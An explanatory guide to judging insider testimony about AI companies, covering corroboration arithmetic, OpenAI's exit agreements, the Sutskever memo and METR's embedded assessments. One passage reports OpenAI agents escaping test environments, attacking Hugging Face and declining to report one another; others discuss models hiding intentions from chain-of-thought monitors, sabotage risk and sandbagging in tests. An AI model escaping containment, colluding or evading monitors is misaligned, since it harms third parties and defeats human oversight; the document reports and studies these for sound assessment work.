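The refusal is strong evidence that he valued his freedom to criticise OpenAI, but it doesn't support any particular criticism, because he had not yet made one. He wrote at the time that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company and wasn't sure what he would want to say. He was also still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but could not publish the documents that might have supported it.

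Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value. Mills reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. He told her that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills does not say what the shares he gave up were worth, and he kept his shares in OpenAI. He also gained an audience. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI had received. Coxon could not have expected that many, and most people would not leave a job at Anthropic to get them. His sacrifice is still fairly good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though weaker than Kokotajlo's.

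Even proof that a source is sincere should raise an assessor's confidence in his claim only so far. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that he believes the claim. If he does, she gives it a 60% chance of being true, because people in his position often misjudge such things. If he does not, she gives it a 20% chance. Overall, she should think the claim is 48% likely to be true. He then gives up a fortune to make it, and she becomes 99% sure that he believes it. Her estimate should rise to about 60%, and no further sacrifice by him could raise it above 60%. To be more confident than that, she needs to know more about what he saw and how well he understood it.

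Kokotajlo's own experience shows that a sincere expert can be wrong. In 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped from isolated test environments, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the software platform Hugging Face. Kokotajlo told NPR that he had expected agents like these to report one another to humans. Outside investigators found that at most six had considered doing so, and none did. He volunteered the mistake, and it does not suggest that he exaggerates danger, because his expectation was too optimistic. But what he had given up two years earlier did not make him better at predicting the agents' behavior.

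Sacrificing something for a belief may make a source's later testimony less accurate. Someone who has given up most of his family's savings over a belief will find it painful to conclude that he was wrong. An assessor who interviews him two years later should ask whether anything has changed his mind since, and be a little wary of his testimony if nothing has.

### Whether alarm is a form of marketing

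Sceptics can argue that warnings from AI companies are a kind of advertising. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may attract investors, customers and recruits. The warning may also encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Staff who own shares profit from this, even if nobody tells them what to say. Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in his resignation thread, so he evidently expected the accusation.

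Many alarmed staff lose by speaking, which makes their warnings less likely to be advertising. Kokotajlo risked $2 million, and Coxon left before he owned any of Anthropic's shares. This argument works well for people who resign but less well for those who stay, because they may risk very little by giving a warning, especially if their chief executive has already said the same thing in public. Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports, and published a plan to continue building.

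A better test is whether an advertiser would choose the warning. An advertiser might choose Coxon's prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything", but not his statement that neither company is acting responsibly. According to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has good intentions but no plan to avoid AI that people could not control. A spokesperson replied that the company builds models "with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The marketing objection is a reason to discount claims about how powerful the models are, particularly when shareholders make them. It has much less force against claims that a company's own safeguards are failing, which is what a risk assessor most needs to know.

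The objection also predicts that companies will publicise frightening incidents, but OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack does not fit that prediction well. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found that the attack was larger and more severe than first reported. NPR reports that independent researchers later discovered further incidents, which they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. A company that profited from fear would have had little reason to hide them. Companies may well prefer discussing dangers in the distant future to discussing recent incidents.

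None of this shows that the alarmed staff are right about extinction. In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NPR found that many researchers, but not all, share his concerns or a version of them. "Could" also covers a wide range of probabilities. KSL reported that Hubinger put the chance at under 10% over the next decade, whereas paddo writes that Anthropic's alignment lead put it at over 10% this decade. Hubinger also pointed out that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present models have little chance of gaining that kind of power. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, Coxon's sentence is a message that the risk is not negligible, and an assessor should not try to derive a number from it.

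A source's motive is a reason to check a claim, not to discard it. Almost everyone who knows enough about an AI company to be useful has a stake in it, so an assessor who rejected every interested source would have hardly anyone left to interview. Suppose a researcher who owns shares in a rival reports that his old team skipped a test. If the team's records show that nobody ran the test, the assessor can accept his claim despite the shares. If she can't see the records, the shares matter a great deal, because she has to judge how likely he would have been to say the same thing even if the team had run the test.

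## Checking a claim against documents and independent sources

In the invented example of the shortened test, one researcher's statement had a likelihood ratio of 6 and raised the assessor's estimate from 10% to 40%. To raise it further, she needs corroboration, which is supporting evidence that does not depend on the original source.

### Following up one claim

If a researcher says that a test was cut short, the interviewer should first ask how he knows. He may have run the test, read a revised schedule, heard about the cut from a colleague, or guessed it from how early the results arrived. His answer may well combine these. For example, he may have read in the schedule that the test would end after one week, but heard from a colleague that managers wanted to launch before a competitor. The interviewer should record the cut and the reason for it as separate claims, because the colleague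 could be wrong about the reason even if the schedule is right.

When an insider repeats something he heard, the interviewer needs to find out who told him and how that person knew, and keep tracing the claim back until she reaches someone who was there or can get no further. She should do the same with everyone who supports his account. If two researchers both heard the claim from the same test engineer, she should interview the engineer.

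She should also ask for documents. The researcher may break his contract or reveal himself as the source if he hands over the schedule, but he can tell her that it exists and who keeps it. If the company cooperates, she can request the schedules of every test in the past year, so that her request does not point to him.

Even if he gives her no document, she can work out what records the event should have left. Four weeks of testing would normally leave computer logs in all four weeks. Suppose the logs have a 95% chance of showing testing in the third week if the company ran the full test, and a 10% chance if it stopped after one week, because another team might have used the same machines. If the logs for that week are empty, the likelihood ratio in favour of a cut is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and her estimate of the probability that the company cut the test short rises from 40% to 92%. If they show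 testing, her estimate falls to about 7%.

Once the researcher has the records, she should put the claim to the company. A reply that the company takes testing seriously is almost worthless, because the company would say so whether or not the claim was true. A specific denial is more useful, since she can check it. The company might also confirm the cut but say that new software does four weeks' work in one. She would then be right that the cut happened but perhaps wrong about its importance.

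She should also talk to someone who knows what happened and has a reason to deny it, such as the manager responsible for the launch date. If he confirms the cut, that is strong evidence, because he is unlikely to have made it up. A denial without supporting evidence is much weaker evidence.

Finally, she can ask the researcher for a prediction with a date. He might give an 80% chance that the company will also test its next model for less than four weeks. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. He would score 0.04 if it did and 0.64 if it did not, while someone who answered 50% would score 0.25 either way. One prediction proves little, but an insider who keeps scoring better than outsiders on the same questions probably knows something they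 don't.

### How much three witnesses add

The assessor now asks two more researchers, and both tell her that the company cut the test. The three statements are independent if, whether the claim is true or false, one researcher's statement does not change the chance that another will say the same. In that case, she can multiply their likelihood ratios to get 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 216:9, or 24:1, and her estimate rises to 96%.

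If all three only repeated what one test engineer told them, the second and third accounts add almost nothing. The combined ratio stays near 6 and the estimate near 40%, even if 30 people repeat the story. This is circular reporting, in which several reports seem independent but come from one source. Intelligence agencies know the danger of relying on one source from the case of Curveball, an Iraqi informant whose false claims about weapons helped the US government justify the 2003 invasion.

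Some cases fall in between. If two of the researchers heard it from the engineer and the third saw the schedule himself, there are two origins, so the combined ratio is 36 and the estimate is 80%. Or all three might have read the same ambiguous message from a manager and interpreted it for themselves. The assessor then has to estimate how likely the second researcher was to make the claim, given that the first had made it. If that probability is 80% when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, the second researcher's ratio is 2 instead of 6. If the third researcher's ratio is also 2, the combined ratio is 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 and the estimate is 73%.

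Often she will not know whether her witnesses share a source, and even a small chance that they do makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three rely on the engineer and a 90% chance that they are independent. The probability that all three report a cut is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6³ = 0.254 if the company cut the test, and

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0109 if it did not.

The ratio is about 23, which lowers her estimate from 96% to 72%. The estimate falls because three independent people will all make the same mistake only one time in 1,000, but a single engineer who is mistaken one time in ten can mislead all three. If the chance of a shared source is 50%, the estimate is only 47%.

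More agreement can lower the assessor's estimate. If a fourth researcher also reports the cut, and she still starts from a 10% chance that everyone relies on the engineer, her estimate falls from 72% to 66%. Four independent researchers would all mention a real cut only 13% of the time, so their agreement suggests that they are repeating one story. Finding out where the first three heard about the cut would help her more than asking a fourth.

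A reader who sees only "three employees said" cannot tell whether the estimate should be 96% or 40%. The problem is worse across several publications, because a newspaper, a government contractor and an outside assessor may all have interviewed the same employee. If each promised to keep his name secret, they cannot check whether they share a source. An assessor who knows her sources can remove most of this uncertainty in one sentence without identifying anyone in a large team. For example, she can write that two people saw the schedule and a third heard about it from one of them.

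### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 documents settled a dispute about the exit agreement that had threatened Kokotajlo's shares. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox published the first report on 17 May and wrote that she had seen the agreement (quoted in Willison, 2024). Former employees had money at stake and possibly grudges, but their motives hardly mattered once a journalist had read the text.

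Altman replied the next day. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he admitted that the exit documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation". He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". His admission was strong confirmation that the clause existed, because he had a strong motive to deny it if he could. People then argued about who had known of it.

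On 22 May Piper published a second article, based on unnamed former employees and leaked documents. Business Insider reported that one of the documents was dated 10 April 2023 and had Altman's signature. It set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and several passages gave the company sweeping powers over that equity. According to Gizmodo, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had reportedly signed the agreement that silenced staff, and some employees had only a week to accept it or give up their equity. The signatures show that both men had the chance to read what they signed, which makes it less likely that Altman knew nothing about the clause, but executives do sign documents they have not read.

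The documents could not show whether OpenAI had ever taken anyone's shares. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that it never had and never would. A single former employee who had lost shares could have disproved the first claim. But the former staff's main complaint did not depend on whether OpenAI had taken shares, because the threat alone could keep people quiet.

Altman said OpenAI was already fixing its standard exit paperwork, and he invited former staff worried about an old agreement to contact him. The company then changed its terms. A claim about a standard contract is among the easiest insider claims to check, because many people have received the same text and no one has to recall its wording from memory.

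### The Sutskever memo

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for being "not consistently candid". It acted partly on a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a board member. Sutskever began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. In October 2025, he had to explain under oath how he had written it, as part of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains parts of his testimony.

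Sutskever wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He had been considering it for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. "Most or all" of those he used came from one colleague, chief technology officer Mira Murati. He said he included them to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence".

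Small pieces of evidence can add up. Ten independent items with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 58. But if one person picks ten damaging messages out of thousands, they are much weaker evidence, because that person could probably find ten about most executives. Nothing in the transcript suggests that Murati chose unfairly, but the directors had no good reason to treat her screenshots as many separate sources.

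Some of the claims had passed through several people. The memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Murati had told him that too, and he didn't check with Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

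Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham could also have been asked. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* mentions that Graham has since disputed *The New Yorker*'s account of Altman's departure, though Mowshowitz thinks his objection does not contradict what the magazine wrote.

For a risk assessor, the most important part of the memo concerned the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviews OpenAI's models before release. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about sending the GPT-4 Turbo model to that board. All the screenshots in this part came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the board had reviewed the model. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position on the review. "But back then, I thought I knew it." The safety board's records could have shown whether it had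 reviewed the model, and Kwon could have told Sutskever what he had said to Altman.

Sutskever did have first-hand knowledge of another episode. He said that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. This was better evidence than the story about Y Combinator because the two could compare what they had heard, although people can contradict themselves without lying.

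The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, so they could have checked more of it themselves. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up. He had kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". That was a reason to secure the evidence first, but the board could still have asked Altman for his side before dismissing him. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. He also said he had learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

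Sutskever's deposition needs the same scrutiny as his memo. He still owned shares in OpenAI, worth about $5 billion in November 2025 according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him a reason to understate the case against Altman, its chief executive. But he also said he had learned no facts that changed his view. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal".

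### What the 2026 trial added

Murati's testimony strengthened the claim about the safety board. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, adds that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". This is better evidence than the memo because she heard Altman's statement herself and testified under oath. But the memo seems to describe the same episode, and its version also came from her, so Sutskever and Murati should not be counted as two independent witnesses. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, also thought that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story".

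Other witnesses supported the broader accusation. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". Toner could judge Altman's dealings with the board for herself, but she also said that one starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever confiding his concerns, so her account is only partly independent of Sutskever's.

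Dario Amodei's notes probably provide more independent support. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to co-found Anthropic, so he saw an earlier period. *The New Yorker*, which reported on both his notes and Sutskever's memos, wrote that the two men had never been close friends but had reached similar conclusions. But Amodei now runs a competitor, and the magazine found no "smoking gun" in either collection. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the two collections as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

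Altman rejected the accusation, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly meant to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. DW reports that Musk's lawyer responded by citing seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman was not trustworthy. Their criticisms may have far fewer than seven separate origins, because Murati, Sutskever and the directors had shared information before the dismissal. The criticisms would be stronger evidence if each official had caught Altman in a different lie.

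Sutskever's change of mind in 2023 is weaker evidence for Altman than it looks. Within days of voting to dismiss him, Sutskever signed a letter asking for his return, but he told the court that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati gave a similar reason for her efforts to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). More than 700 of about 770 employees also threatened to leave unless he returned, but hardly any of them could have read the memo.

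After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company said the review had found that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI never published a full report, so readers cannot tell which of the memo's claims the lawyers checked. The trial of Musk's lawsuit did not settle the memo's claims either, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

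### Which claims an assessor can check

Claims about dates, tests, contracts and budgets are the easiest to check because these usually leave records. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Mowshowitz quotes *The New Yorker*'s report that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at between 1% and 2%. An assessor with the company's allocation records could check that figure directly, even if all four were repeating one colleague's estimate.

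A speaker's intentions are harder to check. If the legal department's records showed that it had never cleared a model to skip review, Altman's statement to Murati would be false, but he might have believed it because he misunderstood a lawyer. The Verge (2026) lists emails and diary entries that the lawsuit brought to light. Such records from the time can help because people are often franker in them than in court, though a diary entry can also record a passing mood.

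When an insider calls a company's culture "lax", the assessor can ask him for incidents, then count how many launches in the past year went ahead before the required tests were finished. The count will not capture everything he meant, and two assessors could still disagree about how many such launches make a culture lax.

Nobody can yet check an insider's forecast that a company will lose control of a model by 2030, but the assessor can record the insider's probability and what would count as losing control, so that someone can score the forecast in 2030.

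## Outside assessors who interview staff inside the company

The company owns the records that could settle a claim about a skipped test. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some outside assessors study internal records and talk to staff. An assessor who can do both is much better able to check what people tell her, but she needs the company's permission to be there, and the company can usually remove things from what she publishes.

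### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low and asked METR to comment publicly on its argument. METR agreed that the risk was low. An appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how METR checked Anthropic's statements.

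METR began with a checklist of assumptions its judgment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not withheld anything else researchers would consider essential. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

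METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to find out whether the company had misrepresented anything. Employees who have read their employer's official answers may repeat them or hesitate to contradict them, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Anthropic posted an open call for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal Slack. It also let METR privately contact the volunteers and other employees to arrange one-to-one interviews, so METR did not have to rely only on volunteers.

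METR had interviewed one employee by the time it finished the review. It "did not notice substantial inconsistencies" between what this person believed and what the company had written.

METR had also asked Anthropic to let staff read the completed checklist. This is another useful check, because an employee who spots a false answer can object without being asked. But an employee who has read the answers can no longer take part in a blind interview, so an assessor who wants both checks should hold the interviews before the company shares the checklist.

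The most important correction came from a follow-up question, not from either of these. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads its reasoning would then miss them. METR listed this possibility among its three significant objections to the final version, though it did not think any of them overturned the conclusion.

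### What one interview could detect

METR's interviews could catch an answer that Anthropic's researchers knew to be false. Suppose the checklist contained one such answer, and one in five of the employees METR might interview would know this and say so. One interview would have a 20% chance of exposing it, and ten would have an 89% chance. If METR initially put the chance of a false answer at 10%, one interview without a contradiction should have lowered that only to about 8%.

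More interviews would have done little to expose a mistake that everyone shared. Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer about training pressure, since it corrected the answer itself after rechecking it. An honest employee with the same belief would have confirmed the answer, and METR would have recorded one more consistent reply. METR's written question worked better because it made the company investigate. An interview could have had the same effect if the employee had happened to work on that part of the training.

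METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report, and that it had received no reports of the company breaking its safety policy on sabotage. This is weak evidence that staff had no complaints, because an employee who distrusted the company's channel would not have used it.

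### Eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026

A year later METR got much more access. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

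METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous.

The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR could have calculated all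 of these figures without interviewing anyone.

### What the interviews added to the data

The interviews helped explain why the pace had risen, which test scores cannot do. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more. This explains how AI could speed up research, and an assessor can check it by counting experiments in the company's logs. Another interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR had the staff numbers, so it could compare that opinion with how fast the company had grown.

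METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then on the simplest reading Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, compared with 1.5 times if AI caused half. METR could use the data to confidently rule out faster growth in training compute, but had to rely much more on judgment to divide the acceleration among AI, new staff and better ideas.

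Researchers also described "signs of life", early hints that AI might soon make important contributions to model training without human help. METR found that AI could not yet do this for the most important parts of the process. The claim that it might happen soon is a forecast, unlike the researchers' accounts of what they had recently seen models do.

Anthropic had also run informal polls on Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. In October, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12. METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's 16-person survey was little evidence about risk, and it treated these polls as very loose evidence too. Slack normally shows who chose each emoji, so voters probably knew their colleagues could see their answers.

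Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company may have only about doubled its pace. Suppose an experiment takes one day of a researcher's work and one day of computer time. If AI makes the researcher's part 12 times faster, the experiment still takes just over a day instead of two, so it is about 1.85 times as fast overall.

An interviewer can find out what an employee means by such a number. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research suggested a strict interpretation of the company's earlier figure of four times, under which Anthropic would be equally happy without AI if each technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. An employee who has just said "12 times" might give a much lower number if asked to use this definition. METR could have asked its 15 interviewees to do so and compared their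 answers with the polls.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the team does not seem to have set out to prove its findings. But the public version omits most of the evidence that impressed METR, so readers cannot tell how much the interviews changed the team's mind and how much the data did.

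### The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also called an overall speedup of more than two times "plausible".

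The public sentence matches the central estimate but omits the uncertainty, so a reader would take "not yet" to mean that the company had ruled out a doubling, when it privately thought one plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

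In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the team, went further. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, she wrote that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

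Interviews alone would probably not have revealed the difference in wording. An employee would have had to know both versions, notice that one was more confident, and think it worth mentioning, whereas METR only had to compare the two. This is one reason to let assessors read drafts and internal versions as well as interview staff. Drafts can also suggest whom to interview, such as whoever changed "plausible" to "not yet" and could have explained why.

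### Embedded assessors and the White House accord

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates.

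OpenAI followed a month later, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their projects are narrower than a general inspection of the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them or their successors. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI has rules for assessors' discussions with employees and for conflicts of interest.

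OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but agreed that it had not kept Altman's promise. For interviews, the narrow scope matters as much as the length of the stay. If a Transluce researcher reviewing tests for deception hears that a manager overruled the security team, she may have no right to ask for the records.

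OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, because the accord asks for less than Altman had promised. Anthropic describes the commitment as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That description would cover both a firm that reads a company's policies for a week and one that interviews its staff for months. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors hired under that deadline should settle the terms for interviews before signing, because they will have little leverage afterwards.

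### Choosing the interviewees and protecting them

The company can influence which staff an assessor interviews. For the 2026 assessment, Anthropic offered METR interviews with what METR called "relevant staff". Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. A few refusals are usually enough to hide a problem. If only three people saw a failed test and the company is too busy to make them available, the assessor can interview 50 others and never hear about the test. This is another reason for her to draw the names herself and report refusals, including the company's.

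The 2025 arrangement was better in this respect, because METR could approach employees privately whether or not they had volunteered. Holding more than one interview would have improved it further. The assessor also needs to control which topics are examined. Partway through the 2026 assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this and told readers that the check had been cancelled. An assessor could have compared staff testimony directly with company records on this kind of claim.

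Assessors who work inside the company's office can speak to staff more safely because their conversations are less conspicuous. If six METR staff eat lunch with employees every day, one more conversation is unlikely to attract attention, whereas a visitor who books a meeting room will stand out. But the assessors use company equipment, and the employer may be able to read messages and calendar invitations sent on its systems. An employee with a serious complaint would be wiser to use her own phone and meet the assessor somewhere else. Assessors should explain how to do this before anyone needs it.

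If the company arranged all 15 interviews, it has a short list of possible sources for every unnamed quotation. The two researchers whose views on hiring and experiments METR reported had little to fear, since neither was accusing anyone. An employee who told METR that her manager had hidden a result would have much more to fear. If the company also reviews the text before publication, the assessor should show her the passage before the company sees it.

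### What a company can redact

In 2025 Anthropic made small redactions to its sabotage report, and METR publicly supported them. A nondisclosure agreement also required METR to submit its review to Anthropic, which made no changes.

In 2026 Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. Nearly everything an employee says about his work is non-public, so this right covered testimony as well as data. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model.

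These terms make it hard for a company to make a bad finding look good by redacting the evidence, because the assessor can still state her conclusion and point to the gap, but they do not let anyone check that conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore have interpreted it differently. Brinsa quotes METR's view that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

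Anthropic says the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This is believable, and a company worried about a race has an additional reason to keep them secret. But the same details would show how quickly Anthropic is automating its research, which legislators want to know. On 27 November the chair of a British House of Commons committee wrote to the company about the redactions. White (2026) replied a week later, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic could not give the committee the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

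A company could let a second assessor read the redacted evidence in confidence and publish whether she agrees with the first team's conclusion. This would show whether the conclusion depends on one team's judgment, though it would not satisfy a committee of legislators.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Readers who have to rely on METR's judgment need to know how close METR is to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is far too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in Constellation, a research centre it shares with staff from AI companies. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem, and that METR's staff would often have to withdraw if they were accountants auditing the same company.

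Gyges also objects to METR's funding and size. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the foundation expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so Gyges doubts that METR could even record what the company does. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

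METR has disclosed facts that support parts of this criticism. One member of the 2026 team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It says it took no payment for the assessment and used the free tokens mostly for data analysis.

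Friendship between an assessor and an interviewee could help or harm the interview. An Anthropic researcher who has known a METR employee for years may tell her things that he would never tell a stranger, but she may then find it hard to publish something that embarrasses him or his team. If the two have spent years discussing AI risk with the same people, they may also share the same mistaken ideas, so their agreement about what the data mean is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

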